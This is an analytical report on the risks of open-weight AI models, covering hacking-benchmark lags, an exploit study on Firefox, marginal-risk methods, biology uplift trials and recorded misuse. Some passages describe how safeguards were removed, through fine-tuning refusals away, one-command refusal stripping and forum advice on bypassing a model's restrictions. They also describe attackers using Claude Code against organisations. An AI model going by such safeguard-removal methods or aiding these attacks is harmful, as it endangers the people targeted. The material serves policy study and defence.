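Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with figures that seemed to close the gap. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations.

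In other results Z.ai published, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, as Baptista and Chen reported in August. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-writing tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at turning them into attacks, and extra time helped it less.

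Outside testers have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The security research firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. This is the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

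Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines several hacking benchmarks, gives the clearest estimate of the lag. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That puts it level with the best closed models of about January or February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Anthropic's researchers that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview after only about five months. The two groups were probably measuring different things. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, only a little above the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 four months later. Z.ai had trained the model specifically on security tasks, so it may have caught up faster at writing attacks than at hacking in general. The comparison is rough because testers use different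 set-ups. Even CAISI's two reports give GLM-5.2 slightly different scores, 21% and 24%.

### The Firefox study

Benchmarks don't show whether a model this far behind can harm people who use up-to-date software. Epoch's researchers tried to find out with Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Its developer, Mozilla, publishes the code for security fixes before the fixed version reaches users, so an attacker can study a fix to identify the flaw.

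*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. If a user simply visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but a first-time attacker would pay more, since the whole project cost over $100,000 including preparation and early experiments. The team spent about another $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, which failed.

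In an earlier, comparable experiment with a closed model, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, according to a copy of *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. Anthropic counted individual fixes and Epoch counted whole releases, each of which can contain several, so the two results don't show that GLM-5.3 is better. GLM-5.3 could attack current versions of a major browser despite being six or seven months behind on Epoch's own index, which shows that an open model doesn't have to match the frontier to be dangerous.

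### A worked example

AISI's 32-step attack can show how to use these lags to make a prediction. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. GPT-5.5 followed three weeks later, according to Aesop Academy (2026), which summarises a report by the investment firm Air Street Capital. Adding the measured lags to April gives a range of dates for open models:

| Class of open model | Lag applied | Projected date |
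|---|---|---|
| Large, using Epoch's general lag | 4 to 6 months | August to October 2026 |
| Large, using the cyber lags from AISI and Epoch | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| One gaming card, using Epoch's 2025 lag | 6 to 12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 |

Among large open models, the first success came slightly before the projected window of August to November. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in July, about three months after Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was part of a jump in several skills at once, and Kimi K3 had not matched the rest. It was far less reliable on the network than the best closed models and couldn't produce the most serious kind of browser attack. GLM-5.3 came closer on attack-writing in August. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, and Ament and colleagues noted that early benchmark data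 suggested it might beat GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. If it does, the projection will have been about right.

The single-card projection seems too early. Its window opened in October, but in November models that people can run on their own machines still often failed to produce one file that triggered one known flaw, a much simpler task than completing 32 linked steps. The institutes tested only large models on the simulated network, so there is no direct measurement for models that fit on a single card.

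The Tsinghua researchers' trend gives a much later date. On that trend, an ability takes about 22 months to get from a model of Kimi K3's size to one that fits on a gaming card, so counting from July 2026, a model that small would complete the attack in about May 2028. The true date may be earlier, because Kimi K3 is unusually large and a smaller model may already be able to do the same. From a model the size of GLM-5.3, the move to a gaming card would take about 15 months. So 2027 or early 2028 seems more likely than the next few months, but this is an educated guess. Both trends come from tests with short answers, and small models are weakest at long operations.

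Medium models should gain this ability sooner. Z.ai has already published the weights of one, GLM-5.3 Flash, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. Testing it on the same network would be a cheap way to find out how quickly smaller models are gaining the ability.

### What the lag gives defenders

Only people who act during the lag benefit from it. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's engineers credit both more capable models and their own better methods for directing the models and filtering out false reports, in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

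A simple subtraction shows who benefits. If an organisation needs a certain number of months to fix its weaknesses,

months of exposure = months needed to fix − capability lag

If open models are four months behind the frontier, a software company that needs three months to prepare its defences will finish before a comparable open model arrives, but a hospital that needs a year will be exposed for eight months. This assumes that both start when the frontier model appears. Most hospitals have no early access to such models and have to wait for their suppliers, so they would probably be exposed for longer.

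Firefox also shows that defensive work has to continue. Mozilla had used its head start well, but GLM-5.3 still found a way into six releases that autumn because it could study each newly published fix. Mozilla also repaired another flaw that Epoch's team had reported, and that fix should make such attacks harder. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow, since GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to find a way in.

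Once a large open model has an ability, most attackers with some money can use it. They don't need a server, because many companies rent out access to models such as GLM-5.3 cheaply. For these attackers, the further lag before the ability reaches a single gaming card only delays their using it without those companies' monitoring. That monitoring currently offers less protection than one might expect. No provider refused or blocked requests from Epoch's researchers, who had described their work as a security exercise.

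### Why a steady lag still means more danger

People sometimes take comfort from the idea that open models will always be behind. But if the lag stays the same, open models improve as fast as the frontier does. Aesop Academy reports an AISI estimate that the offensive cyber ability of frontier models doubles every four months. With a lag of *L* months, that gives

open ability = frontier ability × 2^(−*L* ÷ 4)

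An open model six months behind would have about 35% of the frontier's ability. A year later, both would be eight times as capable, so the ratio would still be 35%. These figures are rough, since a doubling on a test does not mean twice the damage and the trend may not last. But even if the exact figures are wrong, open models would still become more capable while staying six months behind.

Most targets don't become more secure on that schedule. A hospital's old machines will be as easy to break into next year as they are now, unless somebody replaces them. The hospital is at risk once attackers can get a model good enough to break in, no matter how far that model is behind the frontier.

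For a fixed danger threshold, such as Anthropic's criterion for biological weapons, the lag only determines how long people have to prepare before open models reach it. A six-month lag allows time for about 26 weekly browser updates, but it is much shorter than the years Amodei thinks it would take to protect people against an engineered virus.

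## What a release adds to what attackers already have

Defenders can use the capability lag to estimate when an ability will reach open models, but not how much difference any one release makes, because attackers may already have something as good. Most small models probably add little to what attackers have, since anyone can download much stronger open models. But if developers compare each release only with the ones before it, the total risk can rise a long way without anybody deciding that it should. In biology, where the potential harm is greatest, the evidence about small models consists mostly of written tests.

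### A six-step assessment

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known method for assessing marginal risk. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. The team adapted the method from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before judging how serious it is. One threat they assessed was automated vulnerability detection, in which attackers use software to search for flaws in other software.

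| Step | Kapoor and colleagues' answer in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or governments search for flaws automatically |
| 2. How large is the risk without open models? | Attackers already have free tools for this, and one good flaw is enough |
| 3. What defences exist without open models? | Layered security, defenders running the same tools, and rewards for people who report flaws |
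| 4. What evidence is there that open models add risk? | No known case of an attacker succeeding this way |
| 5. How easily can people defend against the new risk? | Defenders can use the models too, and they have better access to their own systems |
| 6. What is uncertain or assumed? | Defenders will keep their better access to the best tools, and will invest in using them |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was reasonable in February 2024, but the answer to the fourth step has changed. Epoch AI's researchers have since used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. The assumption in the sixth step now holds for only some defenders, since Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and most hospitals did not. If the exercise were repeated for GLM-5.3 today, it would be hard to call the marginal risk low. A weaker model published a week later would still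 get a low rating, because attackers would already have GLM-5.3.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same method to sexual images of real people made without their consent and reached a much worse result, judging the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let non-experts do it, and users could fine-tune the models to depict a particular person. Many of these models were small enough to run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading. A small model can therefore add a lot of risk when it is already good enough for the harmful job and anyone can run it, although it adds little when larger models do the job better.

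Kapoor and colleagues also applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded only that those six hadn't shown that open models made things worse, not that the studies were wrong. Their method doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also lets the person using it choose the baseline, which can be web search, other open models or a closed model. Much of the later disagreement comes from different choices of baseline.

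### The American government's review in 2024

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a report for the president on the benefits and risks of open weights. The agency concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open-weight models, though restrictions might become appropriate later. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it and be ready to act.

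Governments now do some of that monitoring. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in the days between its launch on Moonshot's service and the planned release of its weights. The evidence has also become more worrying, since the open models of 2024 could not have completed a simulated attack on a company network.

There has been less progress on the third part of the NTIA's advice, being ready to act. The NTIA and the British institute recognised that withholding a frontier model's weights is one of the strongest safeguards. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to withhold them.

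### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an August 2025 study of gpt-oss, is the most thorough published attempt by a developer to measure what its own release would add. Most developers had tested how often the finished model refused harmful requests. That test is of little use for an open model, because attackers can retrain it. OpenAI's researchers instead played the part of attackers with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

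The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model stayed as capable as before. They then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology relevant to weapons and another at hacking. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level, and with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, which is close to the criterion Greenblatt discussed.

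| Biology test | Expert reference | gpt-oss-120b after the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the three open models |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
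| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | not stated as a single score | Below o3; clearly above the three open models |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | varies by test | Similar to o3 on average; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

The hacking results were less worrying. The extra training made little difference on professional-level puzzles, and the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each one to solve three-quarters of them. Every model they tested, including o3, scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints.

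OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, in the abstract of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, describes the "net new harm" from the release as limited.

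This conclusion is more convincing because the researchers probably overestimated their own model's lead. They gave it special training but tested the rival open models without it. However, they acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full potential, because their training data was small and their supporting software was simple. The attackers they imagined were plausible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals appeared after the release.

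The researchers concentrated on gpt-oss-120b because it was more capable. That is a sensible way to find the worst case, but it leaves them without comparable results for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version that fits on a gaming graphics card. They warned that "even small-scale open-source models" might eventually reach the "High" level if progress continued.

### Many small steps

OpenAI's researchers also acknowledged that small steps can add up to a large one, which is the main weakness of judging a release by what it adds. Özcan and colleagues similarly criticize OpenAI's comparison as a moving target that the company assessed by its own rules without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

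Suppose the best open model scores 30% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and regulators would consider 60% unacceptable if anyone asked them. Developers follow a rule that a new model may score up to 4 points more than the best open model already available. That is about the size of gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. After *n* releases that use the full allowance,

score = 30 + 4*n*

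The eighth release scores 62%. If developers put out one such release every three months, open models pass the threshold in two years, and each developer can truthfully say that its own model added only 4 points.

Developers have begun to use one another's open releases to help justify their own. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter programming model with three open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Meta found that its model did no better than the others in biology and chemistry, and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. OpenAI had itself released gpt-oss partly because other open models were nearly as good.

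A more recent example is Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters from the American company Reflection AI. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares Beam with 12 other open models and rates its biological risk as "Limited". Under the framework Reflection uses, this means that the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat beyond that from comparable open models. Beam nevertheless scored highest of the 13 on SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens. It got 61%, against 60.7% for GLM-5.2, a difference of one answer in 300 (100 questions with three attempts at each).

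Reflection is right that one answer in 300 adds almost nothing. But the human expert reference score on that test is 31%, and open models have scored about twice that. Comparing a model with other open models doesn't lead a developer to ask whether scores that high are acceptable.

### Ceilings and other baselines

The developer of the eighth model has still reasoned correctly. The seventh is already on people's hard drives, so withholding the eighth would deprive honest users of a better model and hardly inconvenience attackers. Developers therefore can't solve the problem one at a time. Somebody would have to set a limit for all of them before the series reached it.

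That limit could be an absolute ceiling. In the example above, a 60% ceiling would have stopped the eighth release however little it added. OpenAI used a ceiling alongside its comparison when it checked whether gpt-oss reached "High", and Tse and colleagues propose red lines that work the same way. Özcan and colleagues want common, tiered standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some cases, weights available only to verified users.

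A ceiling works only if testers can tell which side of it a model is on. The AI researcher David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, might help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that poor benchmark results do not show that a model's hazardous abilities are gone. Regulators would therefore have to set the ceiling some way below the level they fear, which would sometimes block harmless models.

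They could also keep the comparison but use a fixed starting point. If every developer measured its model against the open models of, say, January 2025, the eighth developer would report an increase of 32 points instead of 4. This would exaggerate what the eighth model adds by itself, but it would show how much the whole series had added.

The other possible baseline is a closed model with working safeguards. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with something dangerous, and the safeguards on an equally capable closed model block 90 of them. Releasing an open version raises the number who can get help from 10 to 100. If the safeguards block only 10, the release raises the number from 90 to 100. The same open model therefore adds more risk as closed models become better protected.

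Independent evaluators found that Kimi K2.5, a large model that Moonshot released in January 2026, was similar in ability to leading closed models and refused far less often. It may have added little to what attackers could get from other open models, but it would have added a good deal to what they could get from a well-protected closed model. Attackers can choose the least protected closed model, though, so the fairest comparison is with the weakest safeguards on a model of that ability. Safeguards were often weak in 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that 89.6% of its novice participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information, even though the main models they used were closed and had safeguards.

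### What biology tests measure

By 2025, closed models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Open models, including at least one small one, have since passed the experts' reference scores too.

The small one is Muse Glimmer, one of the 13 models in Reflection's comparison. The lowest score of any model on the test of practical pathogen knowledge was 48.3%, so Muse Glimmer must have scored well above the experts' 31%. On a test of general molecular biology, the lowest score was 43.2%, against a reference score of 33%. Both tests are demanding because a model has to pick out every correct statement from a list of up to ten and gets no credit for a partly correct answer.

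The human figures need careful interpretation. Experts answered only questions in their own fields, and in the procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe, they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up but not ask a colleague. A working scientist would normally have more time and could ask for help. The tests also measure only what a model knows, and whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory depends on other things too.

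### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models help beginners with biology problems that can be solved on a computer. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task each, with either AI or only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The main models were o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, all closed.

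Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. But the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them, and participants didn't always recognise a good answer when they had one.

Even with the fourfold gain, novices using AI got most answers wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique published on a blog, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The sample was small, and participants knew whether they were in the AI group. The result is good evidence that AI gives beginners access to specialist knowledge, but the study did not test hands-on laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive.

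### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, they worked without instructors on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

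Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, which was completing the three central tasks:

| Outcome | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

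The difference in cell-growing was just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also got further at nearly every intermediate step. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

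This is only partly reassuring, because so few people in the trial finished the central tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial probably rules out a very large effect of mid-2025 models on people like these, but it can't rule out a moderate one. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial. These forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks.

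The participants could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but all other companies' models were blocked. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so in that respect using them was closer to using an open model than an ordinary closed one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

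### Was the problem the novices or the models?

A second look at the trial's records makes it less certain that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from experience, protects society from amateurs, as some people had concluded. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks on the DNA-assembly task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

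So about half of the participants who got started failed before their manual skill was really tested, often after bad advice from a model. If all 60 had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been the more careful workers. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect.

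Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, the possible gain in growing cells deserves more attention than the failure to complete the full sequence of tasks. However, the participants had a stocked laboratory, while a real attacker would have to set one up and obtain the materials without attracting notice. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* leaves open whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect and recommends running them every six months.

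Much of this evidence comes from one organisation, SecureBio. It wrote several of the tests that OpenAI and Reflection used, helped run the computer study, took part in the second look at the laboratory trial and published the essay on tacit knowledge. That may be because its specialists know the most about the subject, but more independent work would make the conclusions more reliable.

### What this means for small models

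Neither study was designed to test small open models. Hong and colleagues allowed only closed models from three companies, and the main models in the computer study were also closed. But small models have since improved enough for the results to apply to them indirectly. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B roughly matches Gemini 2.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index, and participants in both studies could use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The laboratory trial may therefore be a rough guide to what a good small model could do for a beginner now. Such a model might help with some steps but make little difference to the beginner's chance of finishing.

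It is only a rough guide. Small models store fewer obscure facts, and a similar general score doesn't guarantee equally good advice about a failed experiment. Most people in the AI group uploaded photographs of their work, which a small model may be worse at interpreting. Participants could also switch between several of the best models of the day, which someone with one small model can't do. But an attacker could fine-tune a small model on biology and connect it to a search engine, and nobody appears to have published a trial of how much that would help a novice in a laboratory. An attacker could also combine a weaker open model with a stronger closed one, so tests of either model alone may underestimate what the two can do together.

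How much a new small model helps attackers also depends on what else they can use. GLM-5.2 has more knowledge of pathogens than the weakest models in Reflection's comparison, and anyone can use it cheaply through a hosting company or download the weights. Attackers who can do that would get more privacy from a small model but probably no better advice. That privacy matters mainly if hosting companies watch for misuse, and none of them stopped Epoch's researchers from building browser attacks. Small models would become more valuable to attackers if governments made those companies monitor their customers or kept the next generation of large models off the internet.

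## Harm recorded so far from released models

The clearest harm from small open models so far is sexual abuse imagery, although most tests of open models concern biology and hacking. People use open image generators to make sexual pictures of children and of adults who have not consented. Criminals have also built open language models into malware and fraud tools, with much less visible effect. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to an open-weight model.

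### Sexual images made on home computers

An image generator turns a written description into a picture. Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open one, came out in 2022 with about 1 billion parameters, and the first models in the newer Flux family have about 12 billion. Both are small models that people run on gaming PCs.

The best evidence on the use of open models to make child sexual abuse material comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to get it removed. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says that offenders who make this material with AI prefer open models. The models run offline, so no company sees or filters the requests, and offenders can train them further on real abuse images with an ordinary home computer. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, including some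 that reproduced the likeness of known victims.

Some offenders also avoid closed services because the company might identify them. Members of some forums advise one another not to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban people who try. The IWF notes that open generators trail commercial ones by several months, so these offenders accept somewhat worse pictures in exchange for privacy. This is unusually direct evidence that criminals value the lack of monitoring that comes with published weights.

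The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The whole increase came from videos, which rose from 13 to 3,443. Analysts put 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The totals imply that still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. Open video generators became much easier to get in 2025, and the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that some offenders may have switched from pictures to videos.

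The number of still images has since risen again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (slightly fewer than the IWF's earlier count for that year), so the monthly average nearly tripled.

These counts are only a rough guide to the true scale, because they depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts can't see files that offenders keep offline or exchange over encrypted networks. AI images were only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The published totals don't separate open models from closed ones. Analysts' observations of what offenders use and recommend are good evidence that open models are central to this crime, but they don't establish open models' share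 of it.

For adults, most of the evidence concerns the supply of models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux that people had fine-tuned and shared. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, versions made to depict particular women had over 1.4 million downloads, compared with 24,000 for versions depicting men. Some people may have used them for pictures that weren't sexual, and a download doesn't show how many pictures someone made or whether they shared them. Openly sexual versions accounted for about 12% of downloads of Flux versions on Hugging Face, or 291,000 a month.

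Reports from victims are rising too. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of nude or sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may not have involved AI, and the victims usually can't know which program made them. Closed services can cause the same harm. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's Grok made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children, before the company tightened its restrictions.

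None of this abuse needs a frontier model, because making a realistic picture takes no long-term planning or rare technical knowledge. The user can see at once whether the picture is convincing and can try again with almost no effort. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable in 2024, and later figures support that judgment. Image generators became good enough for this abuse while they were still small, so the capability lag between small and frontier models does not protect victims.

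### Malware and fraud with open language models

Criminals have sold chatbots designed for crime since 2023. One of the first, WormGPT, reportedly ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI released in 2021 (Lin, Li and colleagues, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2025).

Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings about models without safeguards, mostly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced members gave newcomers scripts and advice on building cheap alternatives to WormGPT. An earlier study described by Lin and colleagues examined 212 malicious services built on language models, some of which wrote phishing emails or made fake websites to steal passwords.

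These studies show that criminals are interested in open models, but not how many people they have defrauded with them. Investigators can seldom tell whether a person, an open model or a closed model wrote a phishing email, because the emails look much the same. Criminals were also good at fraud before they had language models, and nobody has measured how much harm open models have added, though it could be large.

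The best-documented attack using a small open model involved LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025. The attackers emailed the malware to Ukrainian government bodies as an attachment, in messages that appeared to come from a ministry official. Once running, the malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model from Alibaba, to write commands, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. The Ukrainian team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services.

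MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, describes LameHug as the first known malware to query language models during an attack. The malware used a released model to write commands for examining the victim's computer and stealing data. An experienced programmer could have written such commands in advance, so the model probably added little, although commands that vary from one victim to the next may be harder for security software to recognise. The attackers also didn't need their own copy of the weights, because LameHug sent its requests to a copy hosted through Hugging Face. Hugging Face could in principle have blocked those requests, but it could not have blocked requests to a copy on an attacker's private server.

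A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. PromptLock wrote its attack scripts with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. But researchers at New York University then said they had built it as a prototype, and there were no known victims. PromptLock shouldn't be counted as a crime, but it shows that a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card can write the scripts for such an attack under test conditions.

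In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint says that by June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2, a much larger model, to help with hacking. Some had got it to explain how to bypass its restrictions. An analyst at another company, Halcyon, said that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots could now build their own from GLM-5.2.

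These conversations took place a week after the model's release, and they don't show that anyone had used it in a successful attack. Baker also said that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found in use wasn't very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. The forum posts do suggest that criminals don't limit themselves to models they can run at home. GLM-5.2 has more than 20 times as many parameters as the model in LameHug, but anyone can rent access to it.

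### What the developers of closed models have caught

Some of the most serious documented cases involve closed models. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and extort them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks of users who broke its rules. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also belonged to OpenAI.

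Claude did far more of the attack in the two Anthropic cases than Qwen did in LameHug. The most likely reason is that Claude was more capable, which supports the view that frontier models are more dangerous. The attackers in the Anthropic cases got past a closed model's safeguards, but Anthropic could then close the accounts, warn the victims and learn how the attacks worked.

That same monitoring distorts the comparison between closed and open models. Suppose criminals commit 100 serious attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones on private machines. If developers detect half of the first group and investigators identify the model in only 2% of the second, the public record will contain 50 attacks with closed models and two with open ones. These percentages are invented, but a gap that large is plausible. The record is therefore good evidence that closed models can be used to do serious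 harm, but it doesn't reliably show which kind criminals use more.

### Public copies with the safeguards removed

Counts of altered models avoid part of this problem, because people share many of them openly. Three studies have counted them on Hugging Face:

| Study | What it counted | Number | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs, January 2024 to March 2026 | Models that someone altered to remove safeguards, and repackaged copies | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | No figures |
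| Lin and colleagues, March 2022 to March 2025 | All models without adequate safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598, about three-quarters of them compressed copies | 15,461 per model on average |
| Sokhansanj, 2025 | Models that someone modified to refuse less | 8,608 | Top 5% of providers account for over 60% |

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most recent count of uncensored models, and 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for many laptops. In late 2025, a new tool let people remove a model's refusals with a single command. People published about 89 newly altered models a month before that and about 338 a month afterward. Other users then compress these models to run on home computers. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, which remain available even if someone deletes the model they were made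 from.

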